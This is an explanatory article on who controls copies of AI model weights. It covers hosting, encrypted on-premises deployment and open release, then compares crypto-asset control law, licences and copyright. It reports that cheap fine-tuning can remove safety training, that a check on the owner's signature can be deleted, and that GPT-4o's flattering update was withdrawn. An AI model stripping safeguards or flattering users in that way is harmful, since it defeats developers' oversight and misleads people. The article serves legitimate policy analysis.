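# Control and Possession of AI Model Weights: What a Developer Can Still Forbid Once a Customer Holds a Copy

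## What it means to hold a copy of a model

A trained AI model is, for most practical purposes, a file of numbers called weights. The weights are learned in training and determine what the model outputs for a given input. A small amount of code sets the order in which a computer multiplies and adds them. The developer, the organisation that trained the model, may keep the file on its own machines and answer customers' requests over the internet. It may also place a copy with a cloud company, in a customer's building or on a government network, or post it online for anyone to download.

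Having a copy of a model does little to determine who controls it. A hospital can have a model on its own servers that nobody there can read or alter. A student with a downloaded copy, however, can retrain it without the developer ever knowing. Explaining who can do what with a copy requires a few terms from machine learning and more from cryptography.

### Running, copying and retraining

The largest models of mid-2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Running a model, or inference, means turning the user's input into numbers, combining those with the weights through many layers of matrix multiplication, and turning the result back into text or images. Every multiplication needs the true value of the weight.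 Homomorphic encryption allows computation on numbers that stay encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for models of this size. A model can therefore be stored encrypted, but its weights must be unencrypted somewhere in the machine when it runs, which causes much of the technical difficulty in controlling copies.

Storing a model is cheap, but running it costs more. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested models including one with 397 billion weights from the Chinese Qwen family, in a format that uses one byte per weight. The file is about 400 gigabytes, small enough for a portable drive. They ran the model on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 processors. Each has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the weights alone would fill two processors' memory and part of a third's.

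A copy of a model's weights is identical to the original, and making one leaves the original intact and usable. Economists call a good rivalrous when one person cannot use or hold it without keeping others from doing the same. Weights are not rivalrous, though the machines that run them are. If a thief copies the weights, the owner has no missing file to alert them to the theft. Similarly, a customer who returns the file at the end of a contract has not proved that it kept no other copies.

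Fine-tuning is further training. An engineer shows the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired output, adjusts each weight slightly to narrow the gap, and repeats. This takes far less computing than the original training, and it can remove behaviour as well as add it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) collects evidence that fine-tuning can undo safety training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Lermen and colleagues did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues achieved something similar with roughly a hundred examples. These models are now old, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can at most make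 the work onerous.

A holder cannot use the weights alone to rebuild the model on a different mixture of data or with a different architecture. That requires the training data and recipes, which the developer may have kept, as *Project Greenhouse* (2026), an account of an effort to build fully open search models, points out.

### Keys, signatures and sealed chips

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can restore it. The method can be public as long as the key stays secret. Someone who holds encrypted weights without the key can't read them or use them to run the model.

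Keys often come in pairs. The owner keeps the private key and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Only the private key can decrypt what someone encrypts with the public key. The pair also works for digital signatures. The owner uses the private key to compute a short number from a file, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the owner signed exactly that file. If the file contains a model's weights, changing even one of them makes the check fail.

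A signature doesn't hide anything, though, and it prevents use only if a machine checks it and halts when the check fails. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user with white-box access, who can read the weights and every step of the computation, can remove such a check. If a program runs the model only when given the owner's signature, the user can find the line that tests for it, delete that line, and recover the original model.

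A hardware root of trust puts the check where the user cannot simply delete it. The manufacturer builds a secret key and some fixed code into a chip, and all the chip's later security checks depend on them. Anyone who relies on those checks must trust the manufacturer and trust that the key stays secret. If the key leaks, an attacker can forge the statements the chip was supposed to authenticate.

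On an ordinary machine, the operator can read the weights while the model runs. Asad and Grunseid write that the operating system, the hypervisor (software that divides one machine among several tenants), another tenant with enough privileges, or a person with physical access might also be able to read them. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor whose memory the machine's administrator cannot read or alter. The hardware encrypts that memory with keys the administrator never receives, and it detects tampering.

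Attestation lets a developer check remotely that its model is going into such an environment, and not into an ordinary server whose owner says it is one. The chip produces a signed statement identifying its hardware and the software it is running, and the developer compares this with what it expects. The developer can withhold the decryption key until the statement passes this check, an arrangement known as key release. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that these parts together let a developer put a model on a customer's premises without sharing the model with the customer.

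### Seven powers over a copy

A developer that hosts its own model can, in the list Toh and Jain give, monitor use, cap it, investigate abuse, cut a customer off, update the safeguards or retire the model altogether. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer loses every one of these with respect to that copy. The downloader, meanwhile, can retrain the model, merge it with others, strip out its safety mechanisms, wire it into an autonomous agent and hand the result on. Nearly everything in both lists comes down to seven powers:

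- Storing it: having the file, readable or encrypted, on equipment one physically holds. This is possession.
- Reading it: getting at the true values of the weights.
- Running it: having it respond to inputs of one's own choosing.
- Changing it: fine-tuning, merging, compressing or otherwise editing the weights.
- Passing it on: giving another party a copy that works.
- Shutting it off: stopping a copy from running, even when someone else wants it to continue.
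- Approving new versions: deciding which weights, and which software around them, the machine will accept next.

Monitoring is missing because whoever operates the computer can usually see what people ask of the model, unless the hardware hides that too.

A person can have some of these powers over a model without the others. Someone who holds an encrypted file without the key can only store the model. A customer who fine-tunes a model through a developer's online interface changes it without ever storing or reading it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists this kind of access as a separate level between fully closed and fully open models, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the example.

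Each power also has two sides, doing the thing oneself and keeping others from doing it. Control means being able to carry out one's own decisions about how a thing is used and changed, and to block other people's. (Lawyers use a similar pairing to decide who controls a crypto-asset.) The two sides are very unequal when the power is shutting a copy off. Anyone standing next to the server can pull the plug, so the dispute is over whether a party somewhere else can also stop the copy, and whether the holder can then restart it.

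### Five places a copy can sit

In the simplest arrangement, the developer keeps the file and customers send requests to the model over the internet. Cheng and colleagues note that this puts customers at a disadvantage, because the owner can filter what goes in, alter what comes out, or swap the model for another without asking them.

To the customer, a copy in a partner's cloud looks much like one the developer hosts, but the partner runs the machines. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to Claude through Bedrock. According to Anthropic's customer guide, *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, the model runs on machines AWS manages, and "Anthropic personnel have no access to the inference infrastructure". AWS sets the access criteria for each model separately. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to every Bedrock customer, for instance, while Claude Mythos 5.1 requires verification. AWS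 also keeps a dedicated deployment account for each model supplier, and suppliers cannot access those accounts, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

To switch off Claude in Bedrock, Anthropic would have to ask AWS to do it, presumably under a contract. Anthropic does seem to keep some say over use. A Bedrock customer can request up to 5 million input tokens (fragments of words) a minute "without additional Anthropic approval", as Anthropic puts it, which suggests that Anthropic still has a say in larger requests. The power to change a model is also less clear-cut here, because when a customer tunes a model in Bedrock, AWS makes a private copy for that customer's use. Handing a model to AWS once can therefore lead to many copies, and the customer need not hold any of them.

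With a second product, Claude Platform on AWS, AWS provides the login and billing, while Anthropic operates the service on infrastructure it manages. A customer could buy Claude both ways through the same AWS account, and a different company would operate the model in each case.

A developer can also place a copy of the model on hardware in the customer's building, with encryption meant to keep the customer from reading the weights. Google Cloud offers its Gemini models this way on NVIDIA Blackwell systems that customers can buy, using NVIDIA's confidential computing, which runs work inside trusted execution environments. One option, suited to customers with secrets to protect, is air-gapped, meaning that the system has no connection to outside networks. The developer then can't withhold a key or send a stop signal remotely, so it has to build any limits into the system before delivery.

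*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes private deployments, in which the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits, as common in finance, healthcare and government. The degree of customer control varies. The case that matters most here is a copy on a government's isolated network, with no encryption to stop the government's own administrators from reading the weights. The developer has no connection to that network through which to observe or reach the copy.

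Developers have the least control over weights they publish openly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that the new version flattered its users, and withdrew it within days. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* uses the episode to illustrate what open release gives up, because OpenAI could withdraw the update only from servers it controlled. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), after a public download there is no central point from which to see how people use or adapt a model, and no way to retract it. A fingerprint hidden in the weights may help developers trace copies and descendants of the model, but not recall them, and it is harder to preserve in weights that anyone can alter.

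The table shows which party has each power over the copy in question, based on what the equipment allows before any contract, licence or statute applies. The developer always has its own master file and can do as it likes with that.

| Power | Use over the internet | Copy in a partner's cloud | Encrypted copy on the customer's premises | Readable copy on a government's isolated network | Openly published weights |
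|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | Developer | Partner | Customer, in encrypted form | Government | Anyone |
| Read | Developer | Partner, unless its hardware keeps its own staff out | Nobody on site, as long as the hardware holds | Government | Anyone |
| Run | Developer, at customers' request | Partner, at customers' request | Customer, once the developer releases the key | Government | Anyone with the hardware |
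| Change | Developer; customers only through a tuning service | Partner; customers only through a tuning service | Developer | Government | Anyone |
| Pass on | Developer | Partner | Developer; the customer can duplicate only the encrypted file | Government | Anyone |
| Shut off | Developer | Partner; the developer has to ask | Customer; also the developer, if the key expires or needs renewal | Government | Each holder, for its own copy |
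| Approve new versions | Developer | Developer supplies, partner installs | Developer approves, customer installs | Government, from what the developer supplies or its own staff make | Each holder |

Some cells simplify the real situation. The middle column depends heavily on the condition "as long as the hardware holds", and a partner that is technically able to copy a model may have strong commercial reasons not to. The bottom row also doesn't show that the developer can still choose, in every column, whether to make a next version. *Project Greenhouse* warns organisations that build on other people's published models that the developer may stop releasing, or release on worse terms, and leave them at a dead end. This gives the developer real leverage, but it acts slowly, since those organisations can keep using the copy they have.

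The second row, reading the weights, matters most. A holder who can read the weights can also run them, change them and pass them on. The developer also loses the power to shut off the copy or approve its successor, because the holder can first make a plain duplicate and run that instead. The encrypted copy is the only case in the table where the file sits on the customer's own equipment but the customer does not, at least on paper, gain several of the powers. Which of the seven powers can the developer keep once a copy leaves its machines, and what would secure them: a contract, a lock inside the weights, a sealed chip, or authority over the rules that the chip enforces?

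## Who counts as in control of a crypto-asset, and why weights differ

Lawyers faced a similar question about bitcoin before it arose for AI models. English law had long divided personal property into things in possession, such as a car, which a person can physically possess, and things in action, such as a debt, which exist only as rights that a court will enforce. Bitcoin fits neither category because it has no physical form and gives its owner no claim against anyone else.

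Parliament dealt with this in the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which came into force that December. Vos (2026), in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, says it must be one of the shortest Acts ever. Its one substantive rule is that a thing, digital or otherwise, is not prevented from being property merely because it falls outside both categories. The Act does not list the things that qualify. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in its note *Crypto and conversion*, answers "maybe, but it's not certain yet" to the question of whether digital assets now form a third category.

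Courts can start from who possesses a car, but they need a different test for something intangible. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, chose control, which it saw as the most effective functional equivalent of possession, according to Mayer Brown's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026). The person in control is the one who can let others use a thing or keep them from using it, whether or not the thing is tangible. Weights are intangible and valuable too, but the test only partly applies to them because a good part of it depends on a feature of tokens that weights lack.

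### What the tests require

The most detailed wording is in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model commercial law that American states enact one by one. Section 12-105 deals with "controllable electronic records", a class that includes bitcoin. Under the New York text, New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record* (2026), a person has control if the record, or the system that holds it, gives the person:

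- power to enjoy substantially all the benefit of the record;
- exclusive power to prevent others from enjoying substantially all of that benefit;
- exclusive power to transfer control to somebody else; and
- a ready way of identifying itself as having these powers, for instance by a name, an account number or a cryptographic key.

A holder's power can count as exclusive even if the system restricts what the holder may do with the record, the system's program can take control away, or the holder shares the power with another person. Courts also presume that whoever has the powers to exclude and transfer has them exclusively.

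UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body in Rome that works on harmonising private law, published its own version in 2023. Under its Principle 6, a person controls a digital asset if the asset or its system gives them the ability to obtain substantially all the benefit, to prevent others from doing so, and to pass these abilities on. The last two abilities must be exclusive, except for programmed limits and sharing that the person has agreed to. The person must also be able to show that they have the abilities. The test is purely factual, as Gullifer (2021) explained in *The private law of digital assets* while UNIDROIT was still drafting it. It concerns what someone can do, whether or not they have a right to do it, so a thief who has learned the key has control.

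The Law Commission's description, also from 2023, is looser. Broadly, the person in control is the one who can "sufficiently" exclude others from the object, put it to the uses it is capable of, and identify themselves as the person who can do these things. Transfer counts as one of the uses, not as a separate element. For a model, the uses would presumably include running and fine-tuning it. Under this description, a developer that keeps the only copies of a model on its own servers clearly controls it.

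The Commission declined to put even this loose description into a statute. People who answered its consultation kept raising arrangements that the description fit badly, such as coins that move only with several signatures or that a program releases when some condition is met. The Commission expected more of these as the technology changed. It also pointed to possession, which judges have worked out case by case. It thought the law would almost certainly have lost the nuance it needed if Parliament had defined possession early on.

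Duncan Sheehan, an academic property lawyer, opposed extending possession to digital assets, but he did not accept the Commission's formulation of control as a substitute. Kelvin Low, another academic, and a committee of the City of London Law Society took the same two positions. The committee wanted control over a token to have roughly the same consequences as control over a debt or a bank account. The Commission replied that this approach suits private ledgers, whose members have all signed a contract, better than Bitcoin, whose users have not. Linklaters, a law firm that answered the consultation, saw merit in a separate concept, which would let the law develop differences from possession without importing all the rules attached to possession.

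The objectors have a point, though. Control of a bank account, of a bitcoin and of a locked spreadsheet are quite different facts, and using one word for all three makes it easy to assume that what holds for one holds for the others. There is also no internationally settled definition. According to Vos, a taskforce covering seven jurisdictions, including the United States, the EU and Japan, still listed a technology-neutral definition of control as work to be done in February 2026.

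English courts got a non-binding guide instead of a definition. The Commission had recommended a panel of judges, lawyers and technical experts, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which Vos chairs, set one up. The Taskforce published the guide, *Report on Control of Digital Assets*, on 19 March 2026. Its purpose, as quoted in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Report On Control Of Digital Assets* (2026), is to explain the range of ways in which people control digital assets in practice, so that courts can work out who owns them.

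### A password and a private key

Someone who learns the password to Alice's bank account can see her balance and perhaps send her money elsewhere. The Taskforce does not count this as genuine control, according to DLA Piper's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026). Alice's balance is a debt that the bank owes her, and the entry on the bank's computer only records it. If the intruder deletes the entry, the bank still owes her the money, and a court can order it to pay.

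A private key is different because the entry it controls doesn't record a debt. A bitcoin is part of the blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. When someone signs a transfer with the right key, those computers accept it and the coin moves, whether or not a court would approve. A judge can order the new holder to send the coin back but cannot correct the ledger. DLA Piper reports that, in the Taskforce's view, confusion between the two cases has "led astray Courts in other jurisdictions".

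Having access to a record is different from having the power to make legitimate changes to it, meaning changes that the governing system accepts as valid. A person can have either one without the other. An intruder who breaks into one of the computers on the Bitcoin network can rewrite that computer's copy of the ledger, but the other computers will ignore the result. Someone with a private key and a phone can only send those computers a message, yet all of them will act on it if the signature is valid.

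Gullifer compares a private key to the only key to a house, except that a private key lets its holder change the record instead of giving access to something the holder can use. The data that make up a bitcoin are "pretty useless" in themselves, and people pay for the ability to reassign them. She therefore prefers the view of David Fox, a fellow property lawyer, that a digital asset is a transactional power, meaning a power to make transactions under the rules of a system.

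The key to an encrypted weight file works like a house key. The file's whole value is in the numbers it contains, so anyone who opens it can use them without changing anyone's record or getting anyone's agreement. There is no equivalent of the Bitcoin network, where other computers could refuse to recognise what an intruder has done.

### Co-signers, custodians and issuers

Even with tokens, a person who holds a key may not be able to make a transfer alone. In a multisignature wallet, the ledger accepts a transfer only with signatures from several keys, such as two out of two or two out of three. (Chip makers can similarly require several signatures before a device accepts new rules.) If Alice and Bob hold one key each and the wallet needs both, each can block a transfer but neither can make one alone. Under the New York rule, both have control, because a power still counts as exclusive when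 it is shared.

There are two exceptions. Alice lacks control if she needs Bob's signature to move the coins and either Bob can move them without hers or Bob transferred them to her. A seller who keeps a necessary co-signature has therefore not handed over control, regardless of how the deal is labelled in the contract. If any two of three signatures are enough, Alice's position is easier because she can go to Carol if Bob refuses.

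Many token owners have no key. They leave their coins with an exchange or another custodian, which holds the keys and gives them a login. Under the New York rule, such a customer has control through the custodian if the custodian has control and acknowledges having it on the customer's behalf. Whether the customer still owns the coins is a separate question. Gullifer distinguishes a custodian that holds coins on trust, where the customer still has property in them, from a platform that takes both control and ownership and only promises to return an equivalent amount. Her example of such a platform is Celsius, which lent out its clients' coins. If a platform like this becomes insolvent, its customers are creditors, much as depositors are when a bank fails, even though their login may look the same as one from a custodian that holds coins on trust.

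Issuers of stablecoins, tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, can do more than a co-signer. Tether, which issues the best-known stablecoin, wrote its token's Ethereum program so that the company can block an address and then destroy the tokens there. The holder of a blocked address still has the private key, and the key still produces valid signatures, but the program rejects transfers from that address. The holder can therefore make legitimate changes only while the issuer leaves the address unblocked.

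It isn't obvious how the New York rule applies to this. Before a freeze, the holder probably has control, because they can pay anyone without the issuer acting, and a system may limit the use of a record without making the holder's power less exclusive. After a freeze, the holder can do nothing with the tokens unless Tether lifts the block, while Tether can destroy them on its own and issue others. The holder's position then looks much like Alice's when Bob can move the coins without her.

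Holding a private key therefore gives less control over a crypto-asset than the phrase "not your keys, not your coins" suggests. Control depends on who can make a change, who can block it, and who can alter the rules that determine whether it is valid. In all these arrangements, though, the parties are competing over one token, and the ledger records one location for it.

### Alice sends Bob a bitcoin, then a model

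A bitcoin that Alice holds is an entry in the ledger, the output of an earlier transaction, and only a signature from her private key can spend it. To pay Bob, she signs and sends out a new transaction that uses up this output and creates another of the same value under Bob's public key. Computers on the network check the signature and check that nobody has already spent the output. One of them adds the transaction to the next block of the ledger, and the others build on that block. Alice still has her private key and can keep a copy of the entire ledger, but if she signs a transfer of the same output to Carol, the network will reject it as already spent.

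Then Alice encrypts a model's weight file with a password, sends Bob the file, and tells him the password over the phone. Bob decrypts the file and runs the model. Alice's own copy still runs, and either of them can send another copy to Carol.

| After Alice has sent it to Bob | Bitcoin | Password-protected weight file |
|---|---|---|
| Does Alice still have the data? | Yes | Yes |
| Can Alice still use it? | No | Yes |
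| Can Alice send the same thing to Carol? | No | Yes |
| Can Bob stop Alice from using hers? | Nothing left to stop | No |
| Can Alice stop Bob from using his? | No | No |

UNIDROIT's commentary on its principles includes a case much like the second one, involving Word and Excel files. A password-protected file counts as an electronic record that somebody can control, because the person with the password can keep others out. But when that person sends a copy, the recipient gets a new record and the sender keeps control of the original. The commentary acknowledges that the principles may make no practical difference to such files.

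Applied to weights, this gives a correct answer that is not much use to a developer. Alice controls her copy, Bob controls his, and nobody controls the model. Alice could try to imitate a real transfer by deleting her file after sending it, but Bob would have to trust that she had no backup. He doesn't have to trust her with the bitcoin, because the ledger shows that her output is spent.

### Excludable without being rivalrous

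The Law Commission treated tokens and files differently because tokens are rivalrous and files are not. Model weights, for example, are not rivalrous because copying them leaves the original usable. Many writers confuse rivalry with excludability, which means that someone can keep other people out of a thing. UNIDROIT and the American drafters define the assets they cover by whether anyone can control them. The Commission preferred to test for rivalry because a thing can be controllable without being rivalrous, and the standard example is a locked spreadsheet. It also regarded control as a matter of degree and rivalry as a yes-or-no matter. Several people can sit on one large sofa and have different degrees of control over it, but the sofa is still rivalrous.

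The Commission treats a bitcoin as rivalrous even though anyone can copy its data, because the token exists through the combination of that data with software that a network of people keeps running. The software accepts only one history of transactions as valid, so copying an entry does not copy its function within the network. Somebody could copy the whole ledger and all the software, as the founders of Bitcoin Cash did in 2017, but that would create a second network with its own coins and leave the original coins with the same owners. In *Tulip Trading* (2023) the Court of Appeal also treated this rivalrousness as a fact about how the software works, which does not depend on law or convention.

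A copied weight file works as well as the original because running it does not require a network or a record of who owns the weights.

The Commission's view was that ordinary files fall outside its criteria. Of the 35 respondents who answered on this point, 20 accepted that view, seven rejected it and eight were in between. Some thought it too strict, including researchers at Queen Mary University of London, who argued that user accounts and passwords now let people exclude others from a file and so make exclusive use of it. The Commission kept to its view, but allowed that engineers might now or later be able to build rivalrous files.

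Secrecy protects bitcoins as well as files, since anyone who learns a private key can spend the coin. But an owner who suspects a leak can send the coin to an address under a new key, and if they do this before the thief spends it, the stolen key can no longer spend it. If a developer's weights leak, the leaked copy will keep working even if the developer changes every password it has.

### When a copy of the weights behaves like a token

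The crypto test applies to weights only if something makes a copy useless to anyone who lacks permission that the system recognises. A licence does not do this, because it can make using the copy unlawful but does not stop the copy from working.

English law already treats one kind of copyable file as a single object. Under the Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023, an electronic bill of lading, the document that entitles its holder to collect a ship's cargo, has the same effect as a paper one if a reliable system maintains it. According to Vos, the system must distinguish the document from copies, protect it against unauthorised alteration, prevent more than one person from controlling it at once, let the controller prove their control, and ensure that a transfer ends the previous controller's control. Anyone can still copy the file, but the copies are worthless because the carrier will not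 release the cargo for them. A copy of a readable weight file is fully usable because its holder can run the model on an ordinary computer without anyone else's cooperation.

The closest arrangement is an encrypted copy on the customer's premises, where the developer releases a decryption key only after verifying what the customer's chip is running. If the key expires every day, the customer can run the model only if the developer keeps releasing new ones. Because the developer also supplied the copy, the customer is not in control, by analogy with the New York rule on co-signatures. The developer can't run that copy alone either, because it needs the customer's machine. But the customer can't run it without the developer and did not supply it, so neither exception applies, and the developer's power counts as shared and therefore exclusive. The developer keeps control after shipping the file,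 as a seller of bitcoin does by keeping a necessary signature. The drafters had tokens in mind, and a court might well refuse to extend their rule to a model, but the reasoning shows that a developer would have to retain a power the customer needs in order to run the model.

The customer here is more like a bank's customer than a bitcoin owner, because the developer's own server, rather than a public network, determines whether the permission is valid. If the server rejects it, the customer's only recourse is whatever the contract provides. The Law Commission made a similar point that when an operator runs a private ledger under a contract, the participants may have only contractual rights against the operator, and no token that they could own.

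The arrangement also depends on the hardware staying secure. The Commission accepted that a person's ability to exclude others from a token can weaken over time, for example if mathematicians find a way to derive private keys from public ones. This weakness is worse for encrypted weights, because an attacker who extracts the readable numbers from one chip once has a file that will run on any sufficiently large machine without a key or permission. Everyone the attacker sends the file to is in Bob's position.

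### What a court will do when someone takes control

Control is a matter of fact, and a person can control a crypto-asset without owning it. In *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li & Anor*, Cotter (2026), a High Court judge, considered a dispute over 2,323 bitcoins worth somewhere between £160 million and £180 million. According to the judgment, Yuen kept his private key on a small offline device with a six-digit PIN, but anyone who knew his seed phrase, a list of 24 random words, could recreate the wallet on another device. Yuen's case is that his estranged wife secretly recorded him to get the phrase and moved the coins on 2 August 2023. She denies any involvement, and the judgment did not decide the matter.

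Yuen says he had the device in his possession throughout, but the words alone were enough to move the coins, and words are as easy to copy as weights. While two people knew them, either could have moved the coins. The first transfer to a new key ended this shared control, and the coins are now at 71 addresses that Yuen can view but can't move them from.

Yuen sued for conversion, the tort of dealing with someone's goods in a way inconsistent with their rights. Liability is strict, so even an innocent person who handles the goods may have to pay for them. The House of Lords had confined conversion to tangible things in *OBG v Allan*. Lady Hale dissented because she thought that once the law recognises something as property, it should give the owner a proprietary remedy. Yuen's barrister argued that the 2025 Act allowed the courts to extend conversion beyond tangible things. On 10 March 2026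 Cotter struck out the conversion claim, holding that *OBG* bound him and that the Act had not changed the scope of the tort.

Yuen could still pursue other claims, including unjust enrichment, breach of confidence and a claim to get the coins back. Cotter remarked that it would offend common understanding of property rights if someone in Yuen's position proved his facts and could recover nothing. Cotter also left room for the courts to develop a new tort by analogy with conversion. The Law Commission had seen a need for one in a few cases, such as when someone "burns" a token by making it permanently unusable, so that no recipient has anything to give back.

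Courts elsewhere have been more willing to allow conversion claims over digital assets. Among the decisions Yuen's side cited, New York's highest court accepted in 2007 that a claim in conversion can cover electronic data, and a New Zealand court held the same of digital files in 2019. In England, a developer could hardly succeed in conversion over weights when the owner of a bitcoin cannot. The developer's other claims would also fit less well than Yuen's, because an order to return the coins would restore everything he lost, while an order to return a copied weight file would give the developer something it already had.

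## What licences and property law let a developer forbid

A court can order someone who has copied a developer's weights to stop running the copy, stop retraining it or delete it, if that person has violated one of the developer's rights. The cheapest way for a developer to get such a right is to write a licence. The developer can send the same licence with every copy and pays nothing more unless someone breaches it.

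Developers have written many of these licences but have rarely sued to enforce them. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found no developer that had sought damages or an injunction for a breach of its model terms. Some had suspended users' accounts, but that does not stop someone who runs the model on their own machine. Henderson and Lemley think developers have good reason not to sue, because it is doubtful that a court would enforce the terms.

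### What the licences forbid

MiniMax (2026), a Chinese developer, released its M2.5 model in February under a licence that lets anyone use, copy, change and redistribute it for free, subject to a list of prohibited uses. Users may not, for example, "assist with, engage in or otherwise support any military purpose". Anyone who passes the model on must include the licence. If a user breaches any term, MiniMax can terminate the licence, and the user must then "delete and cease use of the Model Materials".

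Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image generators, charges businesses to run its FLUX models on their own servers. Its *Overview & Pricing* (2025) lists a fee of $999 a month for up to 100,000 images, plus a cent for each further image. Its *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* require customers to report figures such as the number of images they generate, or to run software that reports them. When the licence ends, customers must delete the models and any derivatives.

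With those last three words, Black Forest Labs avoids an argument that MiniMax could face. A user of MiniMax's M2.5 owns the modifications they make, and the duty to delete covers only the "Model Materials", which the licence defines as what MiniMax itself distributed. Someone who has fine-tuned the model could therefore argue that they can keep the new version. The argument may not succeed, because the definition also covers any portion of the materials and a fine-tuned file still consists largely of MiniMax's work.

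Mistral AI, a French developer, is more concerned with leaks. Its *Partner-served deployment terms* require customers with access to the weights to treat them as "highly confidential", protect them at least as well as their own secrets, and report any leak immediately. Mistral itself can do little to protect the weights. In separate terms for models on customers' machines, Mistral AI (2026) makes the customer solely responsible for configuring the equipment.

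Other developers ask for much less. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights in a 1.56-terabyte download, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). Moonshot AI allows anyone "to deal in the Software without restriction", which includes fine-tuning it and selling copies. Its main conditions are about money. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if its group takes in more than $20 million over any 12 months. The licence has no termination or deletion clause.

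By contrast, MiniMax limited a later video model, H3, by territory. In *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, a question on the model's download page, Shinku quoted a clause that excludes the EU, the UK, South Korea and the US, and wondered how this could work when Hugging Face, which hosts the file, is an American company. MiniMax's *Any License Question Ask here!* gives the changing regulation of video generators as the reason for the limit.

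MiniMax and Moonshot both allow fine-tuning, but a developer could ban it by adding a clause. A contract can cover all seven powers over a copy, even the choice of which new versions the holder installs, because the parties can promise each other almost anything. However, it binds only those parties.

### When a copy reaches someone who signed nothing

American courts usually enforce online terms if the user clicked to accept them. They do not enforce terms that are only posted on a website, and they judge designs in between case by case. Meta and Stability AI require a click before anyone can download certain models from the official pages. But Henderson and Lemley point out that people regularly upload the same models elsewhere with the terms changed or missing. Someone who downloads one of those copies has not agreed to any terms.

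To prevent this, MiniMax requires anyone who passes on its model to include the licence. Mistral AI's research licence takes a more direct approach and grants each later recipient of its models their own licence. Both methods depend on the person passing on the model to keep the licence with it. If that person removes it, they are in breach, but the recipient is not.

Copyright gives open-source programmers a better answer. Copying their code without permission is infringement even if the copier never agreed to anything, and the licence is the only permission on offer. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court confirmed that a programmer can sue for infringement when someone breaks the conditions of such a licence. But courts treat some licence terms as promises, known as covenants, rather than conditions, and breaking a covenant supports only a contract claim.

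A developer can also undo its own restrictions by choosing the wrong licence. Some developers publish weights under the Apache License 2.0, an open-source licence, and add a separate acceptable-use policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the two are incompatible, because the Apache licence grants broad, unconditional rights and lists every condition on redistribution, so a separate policy cannot add limits on use.

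The open-source method works only if there is a copyright to license.

### Whether copyright protects weights

No American court has squarely held that copyright protects model weights, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley Austin. The main obstacle is authorship. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court refused copyright for a picture whose only listed author was an AI system. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026 (Kilgour, *The Founders' Case for Human Authorship in the Age of AI*, 2026), so the US Copyright Office can continue to require a human author.

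The US Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an image generator to a client instructing an artist, because neither decides how the picture turns out. Henderson and Lemley apply the comparison to training, where developers choose the data and the method but the training process sets each of the billions of numbers. A second obstacle to copyright in weights is that American law does not protect procedures or methods of operation. Weights arguably fall into that category, since all they do is turn inputs into outputs.

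The best counterargument comes from ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor runs. No human writes object code or can easily read it, yet copying it has been infringement in the US since *Apple v. Franklin* (1983). A developer could describe training as a longer kind of compiling. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* also raises the comparison with compiled code.

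Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates something a programmer expressed, whereas weights don't translate anyone's expression. This seems right for a model trained on text scraped from the web. It is less convincing for the later stages of training, when a developer's staff may write examples by hand to show how the model should behave. In the similar case of a model trained to hold a particular political viewpoint, Henderson and Lemley find the human control at least as remote as in prompting, but a court might disagree.

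Another argument relies on text the model has memorised. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reads the American statute to mean that a work can be "fixed" in weights if someone can reliably reproduce it from them. A developer could therefore train a model to memorise text that the developer owns, and claim that anyone who copies the weights copies the text. But authors and publishers are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain copies of their works, and this argument would help them. In England the developer would also have to overcome *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, in which, as AIMultiple notes, the High Court did not accept that an image generator's weights were an infringing copy.

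English law has a copyright provision that American law lacks and that could help developers. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation, which describes a developer quite well. The developer would still have to persuade a court that a file of numbers is a literary work. AIMultiple also describes a proposal to remove the provision, so it may not be available for long, though only Parliament can remove it.

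The EU has a separate right for databases, based on investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting their contents. In a 2004 case about horse-racing fixtures, the EU's Court of Justice held that money spent creating the data does not count. Training seems closer to creating weights than to obtaining them, so money spent on it probably does not count either.

The small program that runs the weights is probably copyrightable, but that copyright gives a developer little control, because a holder can load the same weights with different software. The case against copyright in the weights themselves is stronger than the case for it, at least in the US, so a developer would be unwise to rely on winning a copyright claim over them.

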